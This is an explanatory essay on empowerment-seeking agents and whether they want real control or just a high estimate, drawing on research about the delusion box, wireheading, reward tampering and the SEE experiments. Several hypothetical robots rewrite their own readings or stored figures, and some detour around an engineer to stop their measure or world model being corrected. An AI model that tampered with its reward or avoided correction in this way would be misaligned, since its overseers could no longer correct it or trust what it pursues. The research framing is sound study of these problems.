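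Another objection is that a capable policy will understand its own training and think about reward, whether or not reward caused it to. If it then pursues reward as a means to other ends, it may come to value reward for its own sake, since the line between valuing something as a means and valuing it for itself is blurry even in people. This objection is a good one for language models, but it is much weaker for a policy that controls a simulated body from joint angles and positions, because nothing in that policy's inputs describes its training. Most empowerment maximizers trained so far are policies of this second kind. For them, Turner's argument looks right, and the reward signal is the least likely of the candidates to be what they want.

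### Planners that learn what to value

Turner quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, as remarking that even experts sometimes talk sloppily as if reinforcement learners made plans to maximize future reward. Byrnes's own account concerns learners that do make plans. In it, a planner starts with no desires, and an editor receives the reward signal and changes the planner's desires to match it. If the planner rates an outcome at 10 and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the editor lowers the rating of whatever the planner was considering at the time. Because the editor follows crude rules and doesn't understand the world, it may correct the wrong thing.

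On this picture, the planner and editor together form a system that increases reward, while the planner alone pursues whatever has high ratings. Those ratings attach to concepts in its world model, such as food or a friend. The planner wants the reward signal only if its world model includes a concept of the signal and the editor has credited that concept. Byrnes expects this to happen to some degree and to produce a mild desire for reward that competes with other desires.

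If the reward were an empowerment estimate, the editor would push up the ratings of boxes, tools and open doors. The planner would choose by those ratings and might never compute empowerment. The maze planner is different because its program contains the empowerment formula. The usual reply to Byrnes applies to the maze planner. If an agent searches directly for the outcomes that score highest on a given function, it is fair to say that it optimizes that function.

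Writers on AI alignment have had a version of this argument about empowerment. One proposed that an advanced AI should work to empower people, and claimed that human drives for status, knowledge and fun derive from empowerment. A critic replied that this might mean people want fun as a means to empowerment, which he thought plainly false, since children and animals play long before they could know that it is useful. Or it might mean that evolution built in a liking for fun because playful animals ended up with more options. The proposer mostly accepted the evolutionary reading, but added that people learn the use of money so quickly that they may also have a more direct, learned approximation of empowerment.

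The two also disagreed about the AI. The critic thought the proposal was for an AI to form a concept of empowerment from its experience, and for training to then make the AI pursue that concept. He doubted that the concept would extend reliably to futures unlike anything in its training, and suggested that researchers write the formula down instead. The proposer replied that he had meant a built-in objective all along. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because a built-in formula still depends on a learned world model to define the actions and outcomes.

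### Swapping the estimator

With an artificial agent, we can find out which arrangement we have by altering its empowerment estimator partway through a run and watching what it does.

In the open grid with the pushable box, empowerment is higher near the box as long as the sensor registers it, so a planner within range walks towards it. If the experimenter removes the box's position from the estimator's input when the planner is halfway there, every cell scores the same and the planner has no reason to continue. If the experimenter instead reverses the sign of the estimate, the planner turns round at its next step. A policy that was trained to approach the box and is no longer learning keeps walking in both cases, because it doesn't use the estimate to choose its actions.

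| Agent | Estimator altered, learning off | Estimator altered, learning on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that computes empowerment | Changes course at the next step | Changes course at the next step |
| Planner with learned ratings | Keeps its course | Changes course as the ratings change |
| Trained policy | Keeps its course | Drifts towards whatever the new estimate rewards |
| Lookup table or bacterium | Has no estimator to alter | Has no estimator to alter |

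These are predictions based on how the agents work. The nearest evidence comes from Salge and colleagues' work on how changes to the calculation affect what an agent does. They recommend steering an agent by choosing which sensors go into the calculation, for example using only a location sensor to make it concentrate on moving about. They also show that the behavior of an empowerment-driven pendulum depends on the power limit that the calculation assumes. With a low limit, the pendulum swings up and balances. With a higher limit, it can stay hanging at the bottom, because a strong enough motor can reach everything of interest from there, which makes it the better state.

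The alteration has to change the order of the options. Doubling every estimate wouldn't change even a planner's choices, because options estimated at 5 and 4.5 bits would become 10 and 9 and keep their order. The experimenter should also check whether the policy receives the estimate as an input, because if it does, a frozen policy could also respond to the alteration.

A policy that behaves the same after the swap has passed only a limited test, because it might have learned an internal estimate of empowerment that the swap didn't touch. To rule that out, a researcher would have to look inside the network for a quantity that tracks empowerment across many situations, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

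The planner's response proves that the estimate steers the planner, but not that the planner wants a high estimate. A traveller who wants to reach the station will also turn round if someone swaps her map for a false one, but she still wants to reach the station.

### Measuring empowerment from outside

Researchers can also measure the empowerment of an agent that has no estimator of its own. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) did this for language models that read a description of a situation and reply with an action. In one game, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The researchers told the agents to reach a particular goal, collected 800 runs, and trained a separate network on what the agents saw, what they did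 and what they saw later.

The network estimates effective empowerment, which here means the information that an action carries about a later state, averaged over the situations the agent meets. In these games the researchers could also calculate the quantity directly, and the network's estimates ranked the states similarly to the calculated values, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, agents with an open route scored higher, and agents surrounded by boxes they could push scored highest.

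Song and colleagues proposed the measure as a sign of general ability, and found that it rose and fell with success at the tasks. Some theory supports the link, since effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward an agent collects if rewards are spread evenly over the possible states. But this also means that an agent can score highly just by being good at reaching the goals people give it. The prompts didn't mention empowerment, and the estimator worked from records of what the agents had done, so altering it would change the published figures but not the agents' moves. It would take different evidence to show that a language-model agent seeks empowerment, such as an agent giving up some success at its task to keep more squares within reach when the extra squares were no use to it.

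## Imagining cases where the quantities come apart

An agent steered by an empowerment estimate may want something other than a high estimate. On the grid with the pushable box, walking towards the box raises the estimate and also gives the agent more influence on the world and more control over the sensor. To tell which of these it wants, we can imagine situations in which it can get more of one only by giving up some of another.

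### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an intelligent agent would do if it could change its own inputs. Every observation from the rest of the environment reaches the agent through a "delusion box", which runs a program the agent can rewrite. Initially, the program passes observations on unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents that differ in what they count as utility and how they weigh the future.

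The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If P is the probability it gives to the box existing, programming the box has an expected reward of at least P per step. Without the box, the agent earns an average of r̄ per step if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is at most P r̄ + (1 − P). Programming the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

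The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations match its goal, and each step of delay halves the score. It has the box produce the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal. When that sequence takes three steps and actually reaching the goal takes five, the agent will use the box if it thinks the box is more than 25% likely to work.

The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. The box only returns what the agent put into it, so it can't help rule out hypotheses about the world outside the box, and Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not use it consistently. Their argument covers a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works, but they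 expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn this. They conclude that the other three agents are "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value."

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats kept pressing a button that stimulated their brains' pleasure centre and forgot to eat. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as interference with how a reward is computed or observed, which makes it one kind of reward hacking. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to drive in circles. That is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the robot's sensors and reward still work as designed. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized agents, includes a small version of the delusion box, in which one tile of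 a grid world lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads about 10¹⁶.

### Writing its own readings

Ring and Orseau did not consider an empowerment maximizer. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor between two rooms. In the workshop, two switches control two lamps, so the robot can produce four patterns of light, which its camera can tell apart. In the booth, a dial with eight positions puts one of eight pictures in front of the camera and does nothing else. The switches and the dial work perfectly, so the robot's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of readings it can produce:

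workshop: log₂ 4 = 2 bits

booth: log₂ 8 = 3 bits

A planner that computes empowerment over its sensor readings, as Klyubin and colleagues define it, will choose the booth.

The robot has made no mistake. It expects to be able to produce eight readings there, and it can, so its estimate and its true empowerment are both 3 bits. The robot may know that the pictures come from the dial, even though the word "delusion" suggests a false belief.

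This makes the case different from an ordinary reward-seeker's. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 from a referee for winning. If the agent alters its sensor, it sees a 1 whether it won or lost. The paper distinguishes the inner reward, which is the referee's verdict, from the observed reward, which is meant to be a copy of it. Empowerment has no counterpart to the referee's verdict. It is defined in terms of the sensor readings themselves, so the readings the robot gets in the booth aren't a bad copy of anything.

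Researchers have also treated changes to an agent's sensors as legitimate improvements. Salge and colleagues describe experiments in which a simulated evolutionary process rearranged an agent's sensors to maximize its empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. A better layout let the agent distinguish more of the places it could go. The dial also lets the robot produce more readings, but the robot can't learn anything about the lamps from them. Any objection to the booth has to rest on that difference, because both changes count the same in the formula.

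A real room can't give an agent more empowerment than a flexible enough box can. Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of readings the sensor can register, so an agent that can reliably write any of them has already reached the maximum. In continuous worlds, the box also has less noise. The capacity of a simple channel with random noise is ½ log₂(1 + power/noise), so a power of 15 and a noise of 1 give 2 bits, and cutting the noise to about a quarter gives 3. Salge and colleagues note that if one component of the sensor had no noise, a maximizer could put all its power there and reach infinite capacity. Pictures that the agent writes straight into its own sensor come close to this noiseless case.

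Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that can sense every action it has taken. In the maze, each of its 3,125 five-step plans would then end in a different sensor reading. Its empowerment would be log₂ 3,125 ≈ 11.6 bits in every cell, so it would have no reason to leave a dead end.

An empowerment maximizer would also use the box differently from Ring and Orseau's agents. A box that always shows the same high reward is enough for the reinforcement-learning agent. The robot needs a dial that can turn, even if it never turns it. If the dial jammed, even on the most attractive picture, the booth would give the robot 0 bits of empowerment and it would go to the workshop.

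### Whether the dial counts as part of the world

Measuring control over the world instead of control over readings does not by itself change the robot's choice. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) takes this approach, defining empowerment as the capacity from an agent's actions to future states. The dial is part of the world, and the robot can set it to any of eight positions, each a different state, so the booth is still worth 3 bits.

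To change the choice, the designer has to leave the dial out of the matrix C that Shah and colleagues use. If C keeps only the lamps, the workshop is worth 2 bits and the booth 0.

The robot's choice of the booth therefore rules out only some accounts of what it wants. If it knows what the dial does, it can't want control over the lamps alone. It could want control over its readings, or control over the world in a sense that includes the dial. "Control over the world" doesn't describe a definite desire until someone specifies which parts of the world count.

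### A mistaken model that the agent could check

Suppose a console with eight buttons replaces the booth. In the robot's world model, each button lights a different lamp in a distant hall, so the robot estimates its empowerment at the console to be 3 bits. But someone has cut the cable and the buttons do nothing, so its actual empowerment there is zero. The robot goes to the console, and this time it has made a mistake, like Nora when she goes to the cupboard for tea and finds an empty tin.

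Does it care that it might be mistaken? Suppose the corridor has a window through which the robot could see the cable. If its model is certain that the cable is sound, it has nothing to learn by looking. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the cable is cut, and that a cut cable would leave every lamp dark, its expected empowerment is

console without looking: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 bits

look first, then choose a room: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 bits

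and a robot that plans far enough ahead will look.

An agent that only wanted a high estimate would also look through the window, because looking raises the estimate it can expect to have. At the console without looking, its estimate would be 2.7 bits. After looking, it would be 3 bits nine times out of ten and otherwise 2 bits in the workshop, which again averages 2.9. An honest check may bring the robot bad news on a particular occasion, but if its probabilities are right, checking won't lower the estimate on average. So a robot that looks may want either control or a high estimate.

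A robot that doesn't look through the window may just not plan far enough ahead. A spot beside the window gives it no more options than any other spot in the corridor, so a greedy planner ranks them equally. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment was not designed to make agents explore. On their account, an agent's ignorance of its environment doesn't matter if its empowerment is high. They add that a poor model can make a controllable place look random, and that telling such a place from a truly random one is an open problem.

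Once the robot learns about the cable, it will leave for the workshop if its planner recomputes the estimate. Again, it would do this whether it wanted control or a high estimate, because the correction brings the estimate back in line with its actual control. To tell these two wants apart, we need a case where the robot can keep a high estimate that it knows is wrong.

### Overwriting the stored figure

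Suppose the robot keeps its current empowerment estimate in a memory cell. A terminal at the end of a side passage lets it write 99 into the cell. At the terminal it can only stay or step back, so its true empowerment there is 1 bit. For an agent that learns from reward, the cell could hold the reward instead.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. A self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived is tampering with an input. A game-playing program that uses a bug in the game to run its own code and set its score is tampering with the function. For the robot, the booth is a case of input tampering and the terminal a case of function tampering, though they leave agents with intrinsic objectives for future work.

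An experimenter would have to hide the memory cell from the robot's sensors. If the robot could read the cell, its ability to write to the cell would count as control over its sensor readings. A cell that can hold 256 different numbers would then give the robot 8 bits of real, sensor-based empowerment, so the terminal would be another case like the booth.

The robot's model may correctly predict that if the robot goes to the terminal, the cell will read 99 and the robot will have only two options. Whether it goes there depends on which of these predictions its planner uses to score the future.

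### Judging a future by today's measure or tomorrow's

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the function directly.

An agent that scores each future moment by the reward function in place at that moment will step on the tiles so that both rocks and diamonds count in its favour, then collect them all. Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent should score the whole future by its present function, an idea they credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent then sums R(S_t; Θ_k) rather than R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at a future time t, Θ_t is the reward function in place at that time, and Θ_k is the one in place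 now. Such an agent gains nothing by giving itself a more generous function, because it doesn't use that function to decide.

The agent might still want to protect its present function. If it foresees that it will act differently once the function changes, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its later choices will always follow the present function, it doesn't mind meeting the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds as the designers intended. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, express this as the difference between predicting what will happen if the agent adopts a policy now, which something may later alter, and if it keeps to that policy forever.

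A robot that scores each option by the number its memory would then hold will go to the terminal, because 99 is more than 2. A robot that scores each option with its present empowerment formula will go to the workshop, because the terminal scores only 1 bit. The maze planner is the second type, because its calculation doesn't use any number it could later write in memory.

Suppose, though, that the short way to the workshop passes an engineer who will reverse the sign of the robot's measure. The robot would then seek places with few options and settle in a cupboard with none. A detour avoids the engineer but takes two extra steps, during which the robot has 1 bit of empowerment. The robot adds up its empowerment over ten steps, using its present formula. If it ignores how the reversal would change its later choices, it expects 10 × 2 = 20 bits by the short way and 2 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 18 by the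 detour, so it walks past the engineer. If it foresees the change, it expects 0 by the short way and takes the detour. It protects its measure only as a means to being in places where it can do a lot, so any desire to keep the measure is instrumental, though an observer might think the robot cares about the measure for its own sake.

There is a case for scoring the future by the measure in place at the time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which is about people whose preferences change, gives the rationale that each moment should be evaluated by the self who experiences it. According to the paper, this approach can be expected to often create highly undesirable incentives to influence people's preferences, while an objective that ignores all changes is likely to lock in the preferences people started with. Choosing between the two is part of a designer's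 decision about what an agent is for.

### Defining utility over a model of the world

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes to remedy the delusion box by defining an agent's utility over its model of the environment instead of its observations. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car. Engineers specified the car's model of its surroundings in advance, so it is natural to state the car's goals in terms of that model. Everitt and Hutter's chess agent, if designed this way, would aim for a winning position on the board and would gain nothing from a sensor that falsely showed a win. They compare this agent to a person who would refuse to enter a machine that supplied pleasant delusions, and an agent that values only its observations to a person who would enter.

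The robot's version would compute the capacity from its actions to the lamps in its model. The model predicts that turning the dial will not affect the lamps, so the computed capacity in the booth is 0 bits and the robot goes to the workshop.

This only works if the designer can find the lamps in the model, which may be hard if the robot learned the model itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 and not state 2. One model may store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a measure written for one would mix up the two states if applied to the other. They also note that training a model to predict observations does not push it to represent things that no observation could reveal, so if the camera could never see the lamps, the model might not contain any.

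Hibbard's design doesn't help with the dead console either, because the fault there is in the model. It could even make the fault harder to correct. Suppose an engineer offers to rewrite the robot's model so that it shows the cut cable. The robot foresees that it would then leave the console for the workshop, which its present model counts as a move from 3 bits to 2, so it has a reason to avoid the engineer. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that an agent of this kind may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. Looking through the window is different, because what the robot sees there changes its beliefs by the model's own rules. So the robot might be willing to look through the window and still avoid the engineer. It would seem to be protecting its high estimate, when it is trying to keep what it takes to be real control over eight lamps.

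The table gives the choices a far-sighted robot would make, assuming that the alternative is always the workshop and that no engineer is about.

| The other option | Present measure, counting readings | Present measure, counting modelled lamps | Whatever figure will be in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth with a working dial | Booth | Workshop | Booth if the figure counts readings, workshop if it counts lamps |
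| Console with a cut cable that the model shows as sound | Console | Console | Console |
| Terminal that writes 99 | Workshop | Workshop | Terminal |

### Choices made with the difference in view

All three robots go to the dead console, so seeing a robot go there tells us very little about what it wants. The robot expected more control over the lamps, more distinct readings and a higher estimate, and it was wrong about the lamps and the readings. We also learn very little about what a robot wants when it enters the booth because it believes the dial works the lamps. It ends up with no control over them, but it didn't think it was choosing that.

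We learn more from the robot's choice when its model is right about everything that differs between the rooms. If it predicts that the booth will give it eight readings and no influence on the lamps, and still goes in, it must want something besides influence on the lamps. If it then turns down the terminal, it isn't after a high figure in memory. If it instead chooses the workshop over the booth and the terminal, it has passed up more readings and a higher figure, and the natural explanation is that it wants control over the lamps.

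For this to work, the robot has to represent the difference, and Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper describes an agent that does. It predicts both the reward it will observe and the reward a state deserves, given what it has learned about the true utility function. Suppose a chess agent can receive −1, 0 or 1 and does not yet know which positions are good. If it fixes its sensor at 1, it is certain that it will observe a 1, but it estimates only a one-in-three chance that the position deserves it. Everitt and Hutter use the mismatch to forbid such actions. To test what an agent wants, an experimenter would allow the action and see whether the agent took it.

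The experimenter could also vary the number of positions on the dial. A robot that counts only readings will switch to the booth as soon as the dial has more than four positions, and a robot that counts only lamps will never switch. A third robot might add its control over the lamps to half its control over its readings. For this robot, the workshop is worth 2 + ½ × 2 = 3, and the booth is worth ½ log₂ N for a dial with N positions, so it will stay in the workshop until the dial has more than 64 positions. With eight positions, it would make the same choice as the robot that counts only lamps.

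A robot might also enter the booth for an unrelated reason, such as to use a charging point inside, or take an interest in the outside world only for the sake of the booth. Ring and Orseau consider what happens when the environment can overwrite an agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with the delusion box can already give itself the maximum reward forever, so its only remaining goal is to keep its program intact. They argue that, under certain assumptions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It might learn a lot about its surroundings and act on them constantly. Similarly, a robot in the booth that plans far enough ahead has a reason to keep the power on and the dial in repair. If the booth maintained itself and the robot then lost interest in everything outside, its earlier interest was probably instrumental.

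A trained policy is harder to test this way. If Turner is right, a policy that never met the terminal in training has no particular reason to go there, and one that found it by chance might go back out of habit, without predicting anything. Whether the policy visits the terminal is good evidence about what it wants only if we have separate evidence that it foresees what the terminal does.

Even a planner with a perfect model may not use everything in it. The model may contain the fact that the dial doesn't affect the lamps, while the planner counts only distinct readings. When it chooses the booth, we can conclude that the lamps don't affect its choice, but not that it compared them with the pictures and preferred the pictures.

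## Reading the behaviour of trained agents

We could calculate the corridor robot's true empowerment from its switches and dial positions, so errors in its estimate were easy to see. No one has the true value for a trained agent in a complicated world. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, call it intractable in continuous worlds. They judge their estimates by whether they look right, for example whether they are higher at a maze's junctions than in its dead ends. So when a trained agent seems to seek control, we are comparing its estimate with someone's expectation of where control should be high.

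For a long time, researchers studied such behaviour only in small worlds. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put a planner with a perfect world model into worlds of fewer than 200 blocks. For each state it could reach next, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted the different positions they ended in. An agent that could climb built staircases, and when a stream of lava divided its world, it used a block to make a bridge. They remark that an onlooker might think the agent had the goal of opening up the far side, although it was only comparing states one move away. An agent that couldn't climb stayed on the surface. Its estimated empowerment there was high partly because it could dig down, though digging would have trapped it.

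Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained neural networks in small grid worlds, adding an empowerment-inspired reward to the rare rewards for reaching a goal. In one world, the empowerment reward cut the average time to success from 6.7 million steps to 0.67 million, but a reward for novelty, used instead, cut it to 0.33 million. In another, only the empowerment reward helped.

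### How SEE trains its two policies

*Scaling Empowered Agents* applies the idea to much larger worlds. Its algorithm, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains a skill policy and a seeking policy, and rewards the seeking policy with the empowerment estimate that the skills provide. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses "empowerment maximisation" to mean training one policy both to use the current state's capacity well and to visit states where the capacity is high. SEE uses a separate network for each of these tasks.

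The seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps of each episode. The program then records the state the agent has reached, picks a skill at random and hands over to the skill policy, which carries out that skill for 300 steps in the continuous worlds or up to 900 in a game. The agent therefore practises its skills in the places the seeking policy goes. When the researchers trained skills only from the episode's starting position, the agent learned reasonable skills there, but the seeking policy didn't reliably find the places they expected to be empowering.

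Each skill z is a direction, which for the simulated ant is a point on a circle. The classifier, SEE's version of the decoder, learns a map φ that gives every state a position. A journey from s₀ to s₊ gets the score

f = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1

which is high if the journey on the map went in the skill's direction. The reward for the skill policy is

f − λ log(average of eᶠ over about a thousand skills)

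where the second term corrects for how well the same journey would have fitted other skills. SEE sets λ to 0 for the first 30% of training, raises it steadily to 1 over the next 50%, and keeps it there.

If the ant moves 0.3 units on the map, exactly in its skill's direction, then f = 3. The average of eᶠ over all directions on the circle is about 4.88, whose natural logarithm is 1.59, so the fully corrected reward is 3 − 1.59 = 1.41 nats, or 2.0 bits. If the ant goes twice as far, f doubles to 6, but the corrected reward rises only to 2.6 bits. The correction removes much of the incentive to travel further, so the researchers leave it out at first to make the agent explore. Only the corrected reward gives a lower bound on empowerment. The proof that training improves this bound assumes a perfectly fitted classifier, an assumption the researchers acknowledge does not hold in practice.

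### What the agents did

The researchers tested SEE in four set-ups. Two use a simulated four-legged ant in a walled arena with a ball, the third uses a robot gripper with three blocks, and the fourth uses Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. In each, they chose which variables the classifier received as input, and so which variables counted towards empowerment.

| Set-up | Variables that count | Seeking policy | Skills after the handover |
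|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42, including joint angles and positions | Walks to the middle of the arena and stays | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position (2) | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The positions of three blocks (9) | Moves the gripper behind the blocks and waits | Knock the blocks in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | The inventory (12) | Gathers materials, builds a crafting table, makes tools | Build, mine and make more tools |

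The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. After a billion training steps without any reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode. The best earlier method that also learned without outside rewards unlocked about 5.5 after a billion steps. The comparison somewhat favours SEE, because it also simulates 0.9 extra steps for every ordinary one to train its classifier, and these do not count towards the billion. The count includes achievements from both parts of the episode, so it measures the two policies together.

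In one episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that state, different skills made a pickaxe, planted a tree, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy. Early in training, the agent also learned to surround itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. The researchers describe this as building a house.

The house may have a simpler explanation. The classifier's only input is the inventory, and placing a plant or a table uses up a sapling or some wood. Placing things can therefore make a skill recognizable, whether or not they keep anything out. The researchers show such structures from all five training runs, but only in selected episodes, and they don't count how often the agent builds with and without enemies nearby.

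The agent also learned to dodge and kill enemies. The researchers had predicted that empowerment would produce survival, because a dead agent can't affect anything and so has zero empowerment. But almost any agent that collects a positive reward at every step has a reason to stay alive. The researchers also trained an agent with a reward of 1 for each step it survived, and it learned survival skills too, though not the more complex crafting. So the crafting is better evidence of an effect of empowerment than the survival is.

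### Choosing which variables count

When all 42 variables count towards the ant's empowerment, it can produce many different outcomes without touching the ball, and it heads for open space. When only the ball's position counts, walking about adds nothing to its empowerment unless it moves the ball. The restriction applies only to the classifier, and the policies still receive all 42 variables, so the ant can use its joint angles to get to the ball.

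The skills are the clearest evidence that the choice matters, because they take the ant to different places in one case and move the ball in the other. The seeking policy's destination is weaker evidence. The ball starts in the middle of the arena in AntSoccer and 1.5 metres past the middle in the other set-up, so an ant that had only learned to walk to the middle would do well on both measures. Moving the ball would show whether the ant goes to the ball or to the middle. Garg and colleagues did move it, once off-centre and once into a corner, and their estimate peaked around the ball both times, but they were testing the estimate, not where a trained policy goes.

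In the game, the researchers left health, hunger and thirst out of the empowerment calculation, because an agent empowered over its health would have a lot of control over its exact value, and a skill that lowered it would count as much as one that raised it. Ji and colleagues prove a related point, that the variables an agent controls best need not be the ones that matter for its later tasks. The agent collected wood and made swords, but this isn't good evidence that it wants tools, because the researchers had chosen to count tools and materials. With a different list, the same algorithm might have taught the agent to injure itself in various ways.

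Planners are just as sensitive to the choice of sensor. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents that computed their empowerment as they moved. When each agent sought control over its own future state, the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier simulations by other researchers, agents that maximized the number of different views they could reach stayed together and flew the same way. The methods differ in other ways too, but Shah and colleagues stress that the choice of sensor matters.

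### High estimates without control

The researchers warn that a high information estimate doesn't guarantee meaningful behaviour, so they also took measurements that a faulty classifier can't inflate. They measured the ant's distance from the middle of the arena or from the ball, the gripper's distance from the blocks, and the number of achievements. They also counted how many different places the ant, the ball or the blocks visited during training. The distance measures still rely on the researchers' own view of where an empowered agent should be.

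A faulty classifier can inflate the estimate because tiny differences can carry a lot of information in a continuous world. Suppose the ant has fifty skills, and each makes it stand still with one knee bent at a slightly different angle. A precise enough classifier can tell them all apart. Garg and colleagues show that in a world without noise, the information reaches γ log K if no two of the K skills lead through the same state, where γ is the discount on later steps. For fifty skills and γ = 0.99, that is 0.99 × 5.64 = 5.6 bits, whether the skills' paths are a millimetre apart or end at opposite walls. Ji and colleagues prove that there can be arbitrarily many such skills even when all their outcomes stay within an arbitrarily small region.

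SEE adds random noise to the states while it trains the classifier, so that differences much smaller than the noise are of little use. One version of the classifier still overfitted in the 42-variable set-up. It compared the later state only with the exact state where the skill began, so it could learn accidental details of its training examples. The seeking policy trained on its high estimates hardly moved. By default, the continuous set-ups therefore use a classifier that learns from any pair of earlier and later states on a path, which gives it more varied examples.

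Replacing the map-based score with a more flexible network caused similar trouble. In the 42-variable set-up, this classifier gave higher estimates than SEE's, but its agent explored less, ended up further from the middle and had skills that moved it less far. In AntSoccer, the ball visited only 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training with the classifier, against 539 with SEE. The researchers caution that the sizes of estimates from different methods aren't directly comparable, so the behaviour is firmer evidence.

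They also compared SEE with two earlier methods for training agents to seek empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende's VIM and LatentGCE, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2021. LatentGCE learns a representation in which actions affect the future through a simple noisy channel, whose capacity has an exact formula. Both methods use action sequences fixed in advance instead of skills, with 30 steps for VIM and 100 for LatentGCE.

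VIM's estimates were unstable, and very large at the start of training, while its ant barely moved. LatentGCE's ant also stayed put when all 42 variables counted. In AntSoccer it sometimes reached the ball, but then kicked it into a corner, where the ant could do less with it. The researchers had to write much of the code for both methods, because no complete public version exists. Their version of LatentGCE found the best states in two simple test worlds, as the original had, so its failure with the ant is less likely to come from a faulty copy. VIM failed in those worlds too, as it had in Zhao and colleagues' own tests.

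### Control without a high estimate

In Craftax-Classic, the classifier that worked best for the ant gave estimates that collapsed during training, although the agent still unlocked many achievements.

The correction term had a similar effect. With the correction at full strength throughout training, the agent unlocked far fewer achievements. Without it, the agent unlocked more than nine, the most of any version, but its reward no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. SEE, which increases the correction gradually, came between the two on achievements and ended with the highest estimate. On the schedule listed for the game, the correction reaches only 40% of its full strength after a billion steps, so the reward behind the 7 to 8 achievements was not yet a proper bound either.

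The uncorrected version did the most in the game, so ranking these agents by activity would suggest that it sought control most strongly. But its reward grew with the distance its skills covered on the classifier's map, regardless of how well the same journeys fitted other skills. Varied behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent is seeking empowerment, or even that its designers trained it on an accurate measure of empowerment.

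### Gathering empowerment and spending it

The researchers describe the seeking policy as gathering empowerment and the skills as spending it. In their traces, the empowerment estimate rises while the ant walks to the middle or the gripper approaches the blocks, and falls once a skill takes over and moves the ant away or scatters the blocks. These traces come from a single training run with four skills in each set-up.

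Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of ants controlled by other policies. Their estimate rose as the ant approached the ball, fell sharply when it kicked, and stayed low while the ball rolled away. It then climbed as the ant returned and dribbled, and peaked just before the next kick. For a robot arm, the estimate fell when the arm lifted a block. To hold the block, the arm has to keep its gripper closed, which leaves it fewer choices, even though it might seem to have more control of the block.

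An agent that only wanted its estimate to stay high would stand over the ball and never kick it. SEE's ant does kick, because the program hands control to the skill policy after 100 steps. The ant doesn't assess whether this is a good moment to use its options. Over the whole episode, it might seem to save up options in order to use them, but the researchers set the time of the switch.

Garg and colleagues met the problem when they used their estimate to help agents explore. Adding the estimate directly to the reward can keep an agent from leaving states with high empowerment, so they based the bonus on a network trained to predict the highest estimate reached anywhere on a trajectory, before or after the current step. Suppose the estimate is 1 bit in a corridor and 5 bits beside a ball. An agent that has been to the ball is credited with 5 for the whole trajectory, so it loses none of the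 bonus by walking away. The bonus sped up learning or improved results on five combinations of task and training data, and did not worsen results on the others.

### Whether the agent pursues control or the estimate

In the overfitted runs, the ant ended up with a high estimate and little control. The seeking policy did not reject control in favour of the estimate, though. The estimate was its only reward, so it had no other signal of where control was high, and it learned to stay where the classifier gave high figures. These runs show that the training rewards the estimate rather than control, but the resulting policy may represent neither quantity.

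In the successful runs, noise and a careful choice of variables kept the empowerment estimate close to what the researchers regarded as control. An ant seeking to increase either one would therefore walk to the middle, as would an ant that had only learned to avoid walls.

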